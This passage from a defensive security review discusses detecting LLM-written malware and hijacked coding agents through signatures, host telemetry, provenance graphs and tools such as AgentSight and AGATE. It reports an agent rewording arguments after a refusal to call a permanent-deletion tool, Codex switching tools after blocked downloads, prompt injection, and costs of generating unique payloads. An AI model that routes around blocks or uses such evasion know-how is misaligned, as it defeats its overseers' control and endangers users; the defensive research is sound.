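| Encrypting | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Loading and running the others | 0.085 | 0.38 |

The results in the first column are more surprising, because the model wrote substantially different code for the same task without being asked to. An attacker may therefore get new files without trying. Telling the model to vary its code changed the averages for the first three modules only slightly, although it eliminated near-copies among the encryption modules. The instruction mainly affected the loading module, which had hardly varied without it.

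Analysts often group malware samples by structure so that they can treat a whole family at once, but this variety largely prevented that. When Hortea and colleagues tried to group the versions that had to differ, between 88% and 93% of the finding, encrypting and loading modules belonged to no group, compared with only 2% of the sending modules.

Hortea and colleagues also compared the versions using a language model trained to represent what code does. The versions lay close together, and in three of the four modules those that had to differ formed a single group. The researchers treat this as a weakness because the method cannot tell the versions apart. It might be a strength for detection, because a defender only needs to tell them all from harmless code. The method would not help if ordinary programs for finding and sending files fell into the same group, which the study did not test.

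The researchers then tested signatures by searching each set of 100 programs for sequences of up to ten tokens, which are the words and symbols of the programming language. A single sequence from either the sending module or the loading module was enough to match every program in a set. A defender who had only the finding or encrypting modules would have needed up to three sequences. The recurring text was in the code that connects the modules, such as the file name one module uses to load another, or the first line of the function that sends the data. This text recurred because the modules had to work together, even though the encryption code inside a module could be entirely different from one program to the next.

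A single rule on the right joint therefore gives r = 1 in the earlier formula, while each rule in Cork had r = 0 when the next script arrived. Much of this difference comes from how the two studies were designed. Hortea and colleagues prescribed the joints in their instructions, which fixed the names and functions each module had to provide, and the model followed them. The model might have varied the joints too if it had been free to choose them. A program written in one piece would not need joints, and Hortea and colleagues warn that this advantage could disappear with such programs.

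The perfect score is also an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best sequence after examining all 100 programs in a set. A defender with a single captured copy would have to guess which of its many sequences will recur, and the joints would be a sensible choice. To limit false alarms, the researchers excluded sequences made up entirely of Lua's keywords, operators and standard library names, but they did not report how often the remaining signatures would match benign Lua programs. One commercial model wrote all 200 programs, all in Lua. The study did not examine run-time behaviour, so it neither supports nor weakens the behavioural result from Cork.

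The cost estimate depends less on the modular design. A working payload cost $0.41 on average when the model received only the task, and $0.73 when the payload had to differ from earlier versions. These figures assume a discount for prompt text that the model's provider has recently processed. At list price they are $0.44 and $1.16, so 1,000 different payloads would cost at most about $1,160. An attacker who expects to earn even a few dollars from each theft could afford new code for every victim.

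Only the commercial model produced code of this quality cheaply. Hortea and colleagues also tried seven small open models, of 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the file-finding module alone. The largest wrote a working module in 126 of 2,480 attempts, and the others almost never did. Bigger open models may well be more reliable, but they are harder to run unnoticed on a victim's laptop. Malware that needs new code during an attack will therefore often have to get it from a model running elsewhere, and must carry the means to do so.

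### Searching for the connection to a model

Malware that calls a model generally needs an address for the service, an access key, a prompt and code to handle the reply. These parts can stay the same while the model's output changes. In PROMPTFLUX, for example, the key and instructions had to stay the same.

CAIRN (Cognitive Artifact Intelligence Research Network), a research toolkit that Cisco Talos released in September 2026, searches for such parts. (In threat reports, the name may instead refer to an unrelated attack framework.) According to *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), the toolkit works entirely from metadata, such as text extracted from a file, antivirus labels, and records of what the file did in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious programs. Searches are fast because CAIRN does not download or run the file itself, but someone else must already have collected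 the metadata.

Up to 24 filters select candidates. One searches for the addresses of model services, such as api.openai.com. Others search for programming libraries that connect to models, for software that runs a model on the host, or for tool requests alongside terms associated with attacks. One filter finds text addressed to AI systems that analyse malware, which attackers insert to persuade them that a file is harmless. YARA rules then sort the candidates into three tiers:

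- Tier 1 establishes only that AI-related material is present.
- Tier 2 adds context, through combinations of artefacts that suggest the program really uses AI when it runs.
- Tier 3 assigns the file to a named malware family whose fingerprint analysts have confirmed.

A Tier 1 match is not evidence of malice, since an ordinary chat program also contains a service address. A Tier 2 match gives an analyst a better reason to look, particularly if the combination includes a known method of controlling malware. Tier 3 is a conventional signature, so it works only if somebody has already studied the family. CAIRN is therefore mainly a way to find new families in large collections of files. Talos used it to find CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware with a fixed menu of actions that *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) analyses.

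Service addresses are more useful for finding such malware than for blocking it. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* reports that Talos's researchers consider domain blocking impractical against CLOSEDQUORUM because the malware relies on legitimate commercial services. A company that blocked those services would also cut off its employees' AI tools.

Some AI-related text spreads from one attacker to another, which makes it more useful as a signature. Talos traced one passage meant to suppress AI analysis to an instructor who teaches authorised attack testing. The same technique appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in an attack, Help Net Security reports. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the security company Arctic Wolf found over 22,000 distinct files in malware collections that matched its AI-focused YARA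 rules. That count includes files with traces of AI-written code as well as malware that calls a model, and it does not measure how many such files the rules missed.

These traces differ in how long they last. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security says that compiling code removes the tidy comments typical of AI-written scripts. She considers hashes and domains reasonably durable indicators, but says prompt patterns tend to stop working once the model changes. Her doubt applies most to general patterns, because a specific prompt stored in a piece of malware stays there until the author releases a new version, even if the model's replies change.

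### Which arrangements leave something to match

A signature can still match anything the attacker fixed before the model began writing code. How much is fixed depends on where the model runs and how much of the program it writes.

| Arrangement | What may recur | When a signature fails |
|---|---|---|
| Malware calls a model | Prompts, service address, access key, code that handles replies | The author changes or conceals these parts |
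| Attacker's agent fills in a fixed design | File names, function headers and other joints | The design changes, or the program has no separate modules |
| Attacker's agent writes each program from scratch | Standard tools and web shells, if the agent reuses them | The agent reuses nothing, or the code never becomes a file |
| Malware starts an agent already on the host | The malware's own script and its prompt | The attacker writes a new script |
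| Hidden text hijacks an agent | The wording of the hidden instructions | The attacker rewords them, or no scanner reads the page |

Signatures work best against malware that calls a model, because most of the program is the same on every victim's host. CAIRN is of little use against an agent that the attacker runs, because the agent's prompts and keys normally stay with the attacker. Such an agent may still reuse ordinary malware that a scanner recognises, as the agents in the summer campaigns did when they relied on standard tools.

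A hijacked agent is harder to detect with signatures, because a scan of its legitimate program file should find nothing wrong. If a script the agent writes shares nothing with earlier malware, a clean scan is weak evidence that the script is harmless.

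## Recording host activity and linking it to its cause

When a scan of a new script finds nothing, a detector has to rely on records of what happened on the host when the script ran. Windows and Linux can record much of this activity, but each sensor misses some of it, and some of the most useful records exist only if an administrator has turned on the logging that produces them.

### Sensors on Windows

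Sysmon is a Microsoft tool that writes system activity to the Windows event log. Administrators once had to download it, but it is now an optional part of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, according to Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview*. It is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7733 (Dev Channel)* (2026).

For each new process, Sysmon can log the full command line, the parent process and a hash of the program file. When the process runs a script, the program file is the interpreter, so the hash doesn't identify the script. Sysmon also gives each process a unique identifier, because Windows reuses process numbers and an investigator could otherwise attribute one program's actions to another.

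Sysmon also has events for file creation, file deletion and internet address lookups, but Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* lists none for reading an ordinary file. Sysmon doesn't log network connections by default because there are so many of them. In the backup-or-theft example, Sysmon could log the interpreter starting and the archive being created, but not the script reading the documents. It would log the upload connection only if an administrator had turned on connection events. With one kind of deletion event, Sysmon keeps a copy of the deleted file, so a defender might recover the script that the agent deleted.

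Event Tracing for Windows is a more general system that passes events from the programs that produce them, called providers, to the programs that read them. Microsoft's *About Event Tracing* explains that a controlling program starts each recording session and turns on the providers it needs. The record therefore depends on which providers are on and what their developers chose to report. Windows can lose events if the reading program or the disk is too slow, or if a single event exceeds 64 kilobytes. Each session keeps a count of lost events, so a defender can learn that the record has gaps but not what was in them.

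Neither system reliably records the text of a script. The Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) fills part of this gap by letting an interpreter send a script to the installed security product just before running it. Attackers often encode scripts to hide what they do, but the scripts must be decoded before the interpreter can run them. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* demonstrates this with an encoded script that Windows Defender caught using an ordinary signature, even though the script was typed straight into PowerShell and there was no file to scan.

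A script that an agent has just written may lack a known test pattern like the one in the decoded script. AMSI still gives the security product the whole script, including code that a program generated a moment earlier, but the product has to determine the script's purpose.

AMSI also covers only programs that use it. Microsoft's *Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI)* lists PowerShell, Windows Script Host and Office macros among the Windows 10 components that use it, but does not list Python. Python is also hard for other sensors to monitor. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), a design document for the language, gives the example of a company that watches for the download program curl. A Python script can make the same web request without starting curl.

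Since version 3.8, Python has offered audit hooks. An administrator can install a function that Python calls whenever it is about to compile code, open a file or connect to an address, but Python reports nothing until such a function is installed. Python's guidance mentions AMSI as one of the Windows features that the hooks may connect to.

### Sensors on Linux

On Linux, programs open files, start processes and make connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux Audit, which is built into the kernel, compares each call with a list of rules. If a rule matches, the kernel puts a record in a buffer, and a separate program later writes it to disk. If records arrive faster than that program can empty the buffer, the buffer overflows and the system loses records (*Ellipsis*, 2022).

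eBPF lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and will not corrupt memory, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs. The program can record the process, the user and the file involved, and can discard irrelevant events immediately. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, compared the main ways to record kernel activity and considered eBPF the most promising.

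An eBPF program's reliability depends on where it is attached. Many sensors record a system call as it enters the kernel, when details such as the file name may still be in the calling program's memory. That program can change them before the kernel acts, which makes the record false. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in one Linux version take at least one argument of this kind, as do 30 of the 41 calls that Falco's attack rules use. A record made on entry may also describe an action that the kernel then refused.

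Attaching the eBPF program to the kernel's security checks, which run after the kernel has copied the details, reduces both problems. In tests with 50,000 operations of each kind, recording at this point added 0.89% to processor time for network connections, 1.13% for new processes and 7.27% for new files. Each figure covers only one type of event, so a full sensor would add more processor time.

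These kernel records don't show what a program computes in its own memory. The kernel can record that a script opened a document and later sent data, but if the script encrypted the data first, the record doesn't show whether the data included the document.

### From a list of events to a graph

A provenance graph connects these records. Its nodes include processes, files and network addresses. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how an investigator can follow the graph backwards from an alert to find its cause, or forwards to find what else the attacker affected.

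An edge (u, v, a, t) means that u affected v through action a at time t. When a process writes a file, the edge runs from the process to the file. When a process reads a file, the edge runs the other way, because the file's contents may affect what the process does next.

The table gives the edges for the backup-or-theft example, with invented times. It assumes that the interpreter runs the script as a separate process.

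| Time | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Coding tool | Interpreter | Start |
| 10:00:02 | Interpreter | Model service | Request |
| 10:00:08 | Model service | Interpreter | Reply |
| 10:00:09 | Interpreter | Script file | Write |
| 10:00:10 | Interpreter | Script process | Start |
| 10:00:10 | Script file | Script process | Read |
| 10:00:11 | Documents | Script process | Read |
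| 10:00:30 | Script process | Archive | Write |
| 10:00:31 | Archive | Script process | Read |
| 10:00:32 | Script process | Remote address | Upload |
| 10:00:40 | Interpreter | Script file | Delete |

To trace an edge (u, v, a, t) backwards, an investigator finds every edge that enters u no later than t, then does the same for each of those edges. The upload came from the script process at 10:00:32. The archive, the documents, the script file and the interpreter had all affected that process by then. The interpreter had also written the script file. Before that, the coding tool had started the interpreter, which had then received a reply from the model service.

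The trace therefore leads from the upload to the coding tool in three steps, through the script process and the interpreter. It omits the deletion, which happened after the upload and so cannot have caused it. If the record goes back far enough, the next step is whatever started the coding tool. That might be the user's desktop, or an unfamiliar script if malware such as QUIETVAULT launched the tool.

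An investigator with only Sysmon's records could still follow the process starts back to the coding tool. But the graph would not include the documents, so it would not show what the script had packed into the archive.

### Why everything appears connected

The example is easy to follow because the interpreter and the script ran for less than a minute, but the coding tool might have been open since the morning. Suppose it had read 300 files and contacted 20 websites before it started the interpreter. All 320 edges enter the coding tool before 10:00:00, so the backward trace includes them all, although perhaps only one mattered.

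The operating system records what goes into a process and what comes out, but not which input led to which output. If a process takes in n inputs and then produces m outputs, a graph built from these records allows n × m links between them. A browser, mail program or web server can run for weeks, so a trace that reaches one may spread to much of the computer. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

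Most of these links are false for ordinary software. A news site that a browser opened at nine probably had nothing to do with a file it downloaded at ten. More of the links may be real for an agent. Codex, for example, resends the conversation so far with each query, so a web page it read an hour ago can still influence its next command. Even a perfect record of the conversation might leave several plausible causes for that command.

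Defenders reduce the graph in several ways, such as recording only the programs that matter. Houssel and colleagues tested this by running two identical containers (isolated environments for programs) when they needed records from only one. In the test that started many processes, recording added 0.45% to processor time when the kernel ran the sensor only for the chosen container, and 1.66% when the sensor recorded both and a later program discarded the surplus.

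Software can also merge repeated events, such as hundreds of reads from one folder, or divide a long-running process into separate jobs. For a coding agent, each user request would be a natural place to start a new job, although the agent's memory of earlier requests makes the jobs less separate. All these methods risk removing an event needed to explain an attack, but some reduction is unavoidable because an organisation's event stream can reach hundreds of millions of records a day, according to Ciocarlie and colleagues.

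Sensors can also lose events by accident. Houssel and colleagues tested five open-source provenance systems with rapid bursts of 50,000 connections, file writes or process starts. The four that build graphs lost between 90% and 100% of the expected records in most tests. The fifth, eAudit, lost none, but it produces only a stream of events, so other software has to build the graph.

These results are alarming for the tools tested, but the load was artificial, and developers still maintain only one of the five systems, SPADE. The test did not include commercial EDR products. An agent that runs 60 commands in ten minutes is also far slower than the test programs, although one command to build a large project can start many processes. Even one lost record can matter. If there was no record of the script file being read, losing the record of the interpreter starting the script process would stop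 the trace from the upload before it reached the coding tool.

### The missing instruction

Even a complete graph could look the same for the backup and the theft, because it would not include the employee's request, the text the agent read or the model's reply.

AgentSight, the 2025 system that Zheng and colleagues tested on the hijacked coding agent, tries to add this missing part. It uses eBPF to record both the agent's conversation with the model and its actions on the computer. For the conversation, it attaches to the functions in libraries such as OpenSSL that encrypt outgoing text and decrypt incoming text, where it can copy the text in readable form without changing the agent or breaking the encryption. For the actions, it records process starts, file openings and network connections in the kernel, and keeps only those of the agent and its descendant processes.

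AgentSight then links the streams using three kinds of evidence:

- ancestry, meaning that the agent started the process, directly or through other processes;
- timing, meaning that an action followed a model's reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
- matching text, meaning that a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in a later system call.

In the backup-or-theft example, ancestry would connect the script process to the agent. Matching text could connect the reply to the remote address if the model had written that address into the script. Timing would help less with the upload because it came 24 seconds after the reply. Even combined, these signals do not definitively establish cause, since two events can be close together by chance and a script may compute a file name that never appeared in the reply. Zheng and colleagues therefore overstate their case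 when they claim that the combined signals are definitive.

AgentSight then sends the linked record to a second language model instructed to act as a security analyst. In the prompt-injection test, AgentSight merged the 521 events into 37, and the second model gave a high-confidence attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated task. An ordinary provenance graph cannot support this comparison between an agent's actions and its task.

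The other two test cases concerned faults. In one, an agent kept calling a web search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the other, AgentSight monitored six coding agents working together and showed that they sometimes delayed each other by locking files. The three cases suggest that the method can explain different kinds of behaviour, but only one involved an attack. Zheng and colleagues didn't report how often AgentSight would flag harmless work.

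AgentSight was tested on three programming tasks, each run three times with it and three times without. With AgentSight, total time rose by 3.4% when Claude Code examined a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project. The average increase was 2.9%, which matches the AgentSight paper's claim of less than 3%, but two of the three tasks exceeded that figure. Loss of privacy may be a greater drawback than this modest slowdown, since AgentSight copies everything the user and the agent send to the model.

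### Asking who authorised an action

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) approaches the problem from inside the agent's harness, the program that carries out the model's tool requests. In its example, an agent has to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public internet record. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but the value is really the server's password, so the two steps together give it to an outsider.

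AGATE asks who authorised the action and where its data came from. Fixed rules make the decision, with no language model involved.

Authorisation can come from the operator's settings or from an approval through the harness. An approval applies to one session and one exact set of arguments, so the agent needs a new one if it changes the recipient of a payment. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A sentence in a document claiming that the user has already agreed doesn't count as approval, even if the model treats it as true.

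AGATE keeps fingerprints of short pieces of text that the agent has read, along with the source of each piece. When the agent tries to send something across a protected boundary, AGATE checks the outgoing text for those pieces. It can then stop the agent from sending text from a private file to an outside address, even if the agent has permission to use the sending tool. A separate set of rules blocks a few known dangerous commands.

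Zhang and colleagues assembled 153 attack-chain records: 76 from incidents and earlier studies, 49 from tests of how an attack reaches the agent, and 28 from an effort to cover more kinds of harm. They included a record if they observed the agent either carrying out the attack or refusing it, and many of the tests ran without AGATE. The total is therefore not a count of attacks that AGATE stopped, and it cannot be used to calculate a detection rate.

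The tests with AGATE running are smaller. In 12 scenarios involving business tools such as refunds and messages, AGATE recorded 5 refusals for lack of authorisation when the operator had broadly allowed 22 tools, and 11 when the operator had allowed none. In one scenario, a file falsely stated that the user had approved all future refunds. With no tools allowed, AGATE refused the refund request. With the refund tool broadly allowed, the request would have passed the authorisation check, leaving only the data check to stop it. AGATE's protection therefore depends heavily on how carefully the operator writes the settings, and the tests didn't measure whether agents could still finish legitimate work under the strictest settings.

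AGATE also refused at least one action in 6 of 11 benign file-processing scenarios, for a total of eight refusals. Five happened because the task legitimately reused text from a file, and two because AGATE confused files with similar names. The remaining refusal correctly followed the operator's rule. The tasks did not necessarily fail, since an agent may finish the job another way after a refusal. AGATE would probably also refuse backups, which copy private files to another place, unless the operator had approved the destination.

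AGATE's most serious observed failure involved a simulated mailbox. AGATE refused a request because of the data the request contained, but the agent then reworded the arguments and called the permanent-deletion tool. Text matching can fail whenever an agent rewrites, translates or summarises what it has read.

AGATE has another limit that matters particularly for agents that write code. It checks tool requests, so it can examine a script when the agent saves it and the command that runs it, but the running script can then read files and open connections without making another tool request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that processes further down the chain can act without the harness observing them. In one older recording, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, and AGATE's records contained no event for it. Host sensors could record such effects, while AGATE supplies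 the authorisation that they don't record.

### Which attacks allow the link

Defenders have the best chance of linking an action to the instruction that caused it when the agent has been hijacked. The harness and its conversation with the model are on the victim's host, so AgentSight can copy the conversation and AGATE can check each tool request. To block actions, AGATE also needs a harness that allows it to intervene. In the tests, it could block actions in DeepSeek Harness but only record them in OpenCode.

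Malware that calls a model also sends its prompts and receives the replies on the victim's host. A sensor like AgentSight could capture them if the malware used an encryption library that the sensor covered. But AgentSight monitors agent processes chosen in advance, which would not include unknown malware. A defender would have to monitor every program that contacts a model service, or start recording after the first suspicious connection. Zheng and colleagues tested neither approach, and they worked on Linux, while PROMPTSTEAL and HONESTCUE run on Windows. AGATE would not help, because the malware does not have to send its actions through a harness that the defender controls.

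When an attacker runs the agent, its conversation normally takes place on a computer the victim cannot inspect. A provenance graph can still trace a stolen file back through the commands that packed it to the web shell or remote login that delivered those commands. If they came through a web server that has been running for weeks, the trace may also include thousands of ordinary visitors. The investigator can narrow these down by time and may find the address that sent the commands. The trace does not extend past that address to the model's instructions, except in unusual cases such as the intrusion in which the attacker used the victim's own AI models.

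## Why behavioural rules confuse ordinary agents with attackers

Behavioural rules in EDR products judge host records in the simplest way, by listing things that attackers do and raising an alert when a program does one of them. Coding agents now set off these rules during ordinary work, and better-written rules would solve only part of the problem.

### How a rule works

A behavioural rule is a condition on recorded events. A rule against the theft script might fire when a process reads more than 100 files in the Documents folder and then, within ten minutes, sends data to an address the computer has never contacted. The detector tracks each process together with any processes it started, counts their combined file reads, and compares each new connection with a list of earlier addresses. When the rule fires, the detector can alert an analyst or stop the connection.

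As in the Cork experiment, rewriting the script would not stop the rule from firing, because a thief's script must still read and send the files. The rule needs a sensor that records file reads, and Sysmon does not record them. The rule would also miss a theft of 20 files, and a lower threshold would produce more alerts about harmless programs.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Components of a Robust Detection* illustrates this trade-off with scheduled tasks, which Windows starts at set times and which attackers use to keep their malware running. A rule that looks for the hash of one scheduling tool will almost never flag anything harmless, but it catches only that tool. Whenever any program schedules a task, Windows creates a registry key, an entry in its settings database. Attackers can't avoid creating this key, so a rule that looks for new keys of this type catches every method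 of scheduling, but it also flags ordinary applications that schedule their updates.

In *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) call a technique "ambiguous" when its observable characteristics are not enough to determine intent. They recommend adding context, such as the events before and after it, and they score log sources on measures including noise and how hard they are for an attacker to evade. They give no false-positive rates and ask defenders to measure the effect on their own networks. Context should help in many cases, but the rule against the theft script already combines file reads, process links and connection history, and it would still fire the first time an employee's agent backed up the same folder.

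### A week of alerts from coding agents

*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examines seven days of Windows telemetry from June 2026. Sophos selected rule hits from processes that AI agents had started, directly or indirectly, and counted the machines affected so that one busy computer would not dominate the results. Credential access accounted for 56.2% of hits on rules that block an action, and execution accounted for 28.8%.

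The most active credential rule accounted for 42.6% of the hits in its group. It fires when a process uses a Windows function to decrypt the passwords and other data that a browser has saved. Some of the hits came from GStack, a popular package of extra skills for coding agents. Its browsing skill has PowerShell decrypt this data so the agent can operate the browser for the user. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule was right to fire.

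| Agent | What the rules blocked or flagged | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with GStack | PowerShell decrypted saved browser data | Operating a browser for the user |
| Claude Code | It closed the browser, ran a Python script on the browser's credential stores and listed the credentials that Windows had saved | Unclear |
| Codex | It tried to download a program with built-in Windows tools | Installing Python |
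| Cursor | It tried to write a script to the Startup folder | Possibly starting an application called EZConvert |

In the Codex case, the agent tried to download a Python installer from python.org with certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also fetch files. Sophos blocked the attempt, then blocked another a second later when Codex tried saving the file to a different location. About ten minutes later, the agent tried several more variations, then switched within seconds to another built-in tool, bitsadmin, which a second rule blocked. Attackers often use both tools because they come with Windows and attract less attention than a new program.

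According to Sophos, defenders could once tell a live attacker from a simple script because the attacker switched methods after a failure. The agents in the summer break-ins and Codex both adapted this way, so defenders cannot tell from this behaviour whether an agent's goal is hostile.

Another rule, more than five years old, looks for PowerShell commands with unusual text formatting that attackers used as a mild disguise. Agents now generate commands with similar formatting, so Sophos has narrowed the rule. A further 4.1% of blocking hits came from a system that reacted to programs with a low reputation score. None of those programs appeared malicious. A program that an agent has just compiled would normally have no reputation, so these alerts could become more common as agents write more code.

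Sophos also has silent rules, which record an action without blocking it. Most hits on these rules were for evasion (38.5%) or command and control (34.0%), which means communicating with compromised machines. Sophos attributes this to agents making network calls, starting child processes and using command lines that resemble those of attackers.

The percentages show each category's share of the alerts, but not how often agents cause them. Credential access could account for 56.2% of alerts whether one agent session in ten set off a rule or one in 100,000. Sophos does not give the number of sessions or machines behind the percentages. The analysis also does not include alerts caused by developers working without agents, so it cannot establish that agents set off more rules than the people they assist.

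Sophos also had no independent check that the activity was benign. It judged the activity from process trees and command lines, and could not determine what Cursor's startup script was for. A hijacked agent might have produced some of the same records. The data come from one company's customers over one week, and Sophos describes them as a first look.

### Correct alerts about permitted actions

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that handle security alerts. The interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which no security event occurred, from benign triggers, in which the alert was accurate but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. They attributed most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers.

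The GStack alert is a benign trigger if Sophos's reading of it is right. PowerShell did decrypt the browser's data, so a more accurate sensor would produce the same alert. The PowerShell formatting rule is closer to a false alarm because it flagged a style of writing as an attempt to hide something. Sophos could improve the rule by changing the pattern it matches.

Benign triggers, which are alerts set off by harmless activity, were common before coding agents. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues classified 49% of about 115 million alerts at an American supercomputing centre as benign triggers. Their data cover network alerts from 2018 to 2022, and they warn that the results may not apply to EDR. Coding agents probably add to the problem, although nobody has measured by how much.

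Sometimes an analyst cannot tell an ordinary agent from an attacker even after reconstructing a whole session. Elastic, another security company, describes a Mac on which processes running under Claude Code logged in to a web address, opened a local service to the internet and set the connection to survive a restart. These records could have come from a developer managing a dashboard remotely or from something more serious.

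### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis, who studied how to find unapproved agents on company laptops, explain part of this difficulty with a short argument. They describe everything a detector can observe about a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The first part, β, is behaviour, such as which processes started which others, what files they used, and the number, timing and size of their connections. The second part, ι, is identity, which is any text that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher's name, a package name or a website address. Everything else counts as behaviour, including the names of general system components such as the Windows command shell, since those names indicate what a program does rather than which product it belongs to.

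Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only β receives the same input for both programs, so f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is not, the detector must either miss a or wrongly flag b.

For example, a small agent might keep a connection open to a model service and pass commands to a shell. Replacing the model service with a public index of software packages would turn the agent into an ordinary automation script. The two could have the same processes, number of connections and timing, and differ only in the name of the remote service.

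Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the proof is trivial. Its importance depends on how often real programs come close to being twins, and they argue that many do. The command npm install, which programmers use to add JavaScript packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and often starts a shell to run installation scripts. A simple rule for detecting agents checks for much the same combination.

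The argument leaves room for better behavioural detectors. A language model usually sends its reply in many small pieces, and an agent may run a command as soon as the reply ends. Canale and Soulis count both patterns as behaviour, so if ordinary automation lacks them, β(a) and β(b) differ and the programs are not twins. A detector that measured timing closely might therefore separate real agents from real automation without knowing any names, but the researchers did not test one.

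Identity is more useful for finding agents than for finding attacks. An agent by definition uses a language model, so contact with a model service is strong evidence that a program is an agent. The corresponding clue for telling the backup from the theft is the remote address. A list of the company's storage services would separate them if the thief used their own server. But if the thief had an account with the same storage provider, the two scripts could match in both β and ι. QUIETVAULT came close to this when it published stolen secrets on GitHub, where programmers upload files every day. In such cases, a detector would need to know which account received the data or what the user had asked for.

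### A test with twelve agents

Canale and Soulis tested their argument on one Windows 11 workstation. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, most of which kept an encrypted connection open to a real service and repeatedly sent a harmless command to a shell. The agents used invalid access keys, so no model replied to them. One agent used a stand-in for a local model, one operated a browser, and one connected only intermittently.

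The comparison used nine benign programs. Three were exact twins of agents in the test, connected to ordinary services. Five did common programming jobs such as downloading packages or building software. The last ran version-control commands in a loop and had inherited a setting normally used to direct programs to a model service.

Four detectors examined these programs:

- a signature detector looked for the program names of known AI tools;
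- the interpreter rule flagged an interpreter that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell, directly or through a child process;
- the any-process rule applied the same test to every program;
- Agent Detector, the researchers' own tool, also identified the remote service, using a catalogue of 184 entries for model services, and considered other evidence such as settings and local model ports.

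Each program ran for about half a minute, and the researchers repeated the whole test five times. The table counts a program as flagged if the detector caught it in at least three of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Benign programs flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature detector | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
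| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install. Both missed the agent with the local model, which had no outside connection, and the agent that used a browser instead of a shell. The interpreter rule also missed an agent whose interpreter had an unfamiliar name. Of the other programs running on the workstation, the any-process rule flagged a code editor, the Windows desktop program and a real coding agent.

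The precision of the behavioural rules depends heavily on which benign programs are tested. The researchers included the three twins because the rules could not handle them. Without the twins, nine of the interpreter rule's ten alerts would have been correct, a precision of 0.90, and the any-process rule would have reached 0.91. More twins would have lowered both figures. The experiment shows that these rules fail on twins, but an ordinary office might have far more or far fewer such programs.

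Canale and Soulis are also wary of their own tool's perfect score. Agent Detector caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. An earlier version had flagged the benign loop, and the next had missed all four agents whose services shared addresses with unrelated websites. The researchers corrected both faults after seeing the results, so those programs are no longer an independent test. The detectors' uncertainty ranges also overlap because so few programs were tested. When the researchers repeated the five runs with administrator rights, the tool missed the intermittent agent every time and found the other 11.

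The timing of the scans also helped Agent Detector in the main test. The tool often identifies a service from Windows' temporary list of recently looked-up internet names. It scanned within seconds of an agent starting, when the name was usually still on the list. In a separate test, agents that used shared addresses kept their connections open for six minutes, but after 295 seconds the tool could no longer identify any of the services. In normal use it scans once an hour, so it would usually miss such an agent. This problem didn't affect the intermittent agent, whose service had its own address range, but 40 scans at random moments still detected that agent only 15 times.

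The score also excludes three agents that the researchers built to test known weaknesses. One reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, one finished before the scan, and one ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the same computer. Agent Detector missed all three, and including them would reduce its recall from 1.00 to 0.80.

Agent Detector looks for agents that a company has not approved, and the test contained no malicious programs, so even a reliable score of 1.00 would not mean that the tool can detect attacks. Most unapproved agents belong to employees who want to work faster. If an attacker hijacked an approved agent, the tool would still list it as approved. Malware such as PROMPTSTEAL might appear as an unapproved agent if it was running during a scan, but an analyst would then have to discover that it was stealing files. An agent on the attacker's own computer would normally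 not appear.

### Whether to exempt trusted agents

A company that has approved a coding agent could reduce its alerts by setting its EDR software to ignore everything the agent starts. This would also help anyone who hijacked the agent, because their commands would come from the exempt process. For example, the exemption could hide a backdoor like the one MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE arranged for Claude Code to download.

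CyberProof, a security company, investigated a live case in which an attacker used a legitimate coding agent to steal credentials. The agent was digitally signed, and the affected organisation had it on hundreds of devices. The attack exploited the agent's permissions and its trust in an installed skill package, rather than a flaw in its software. Checking the agent's signature or how widely it was installed would only have made the activity look safer.

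A narrower exemption would allow only particular actions. The Hacker News (2026), discussing the Sophos data, suggests limiting exemptions by the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from. For example, a company could let Codex download installers from python.org, and someone who hijacked Codex would gain little from that permission. The article advises against exempting access to credentials, so such access would still be treated as suspicious, whoever was responsible.

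This advice is sensible, but it would leave most of the blocking alerts in place, since credential access accounted for more than half of them in Sophos's data. A company that relied on GStack's browser skill would have to give up the skill, approve its access to saved passwords or keep investigating the alerts. The exemption also has to identify the agent reliably, and a process name is easy to change, as the case of the agent with the unfamiliar interpreter name showed. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends basing exclusions on details that attackers cannot easily manipulate. A verified digital signature is harder to fake, but it doesn't show whether a genuine agent has been hijacked.

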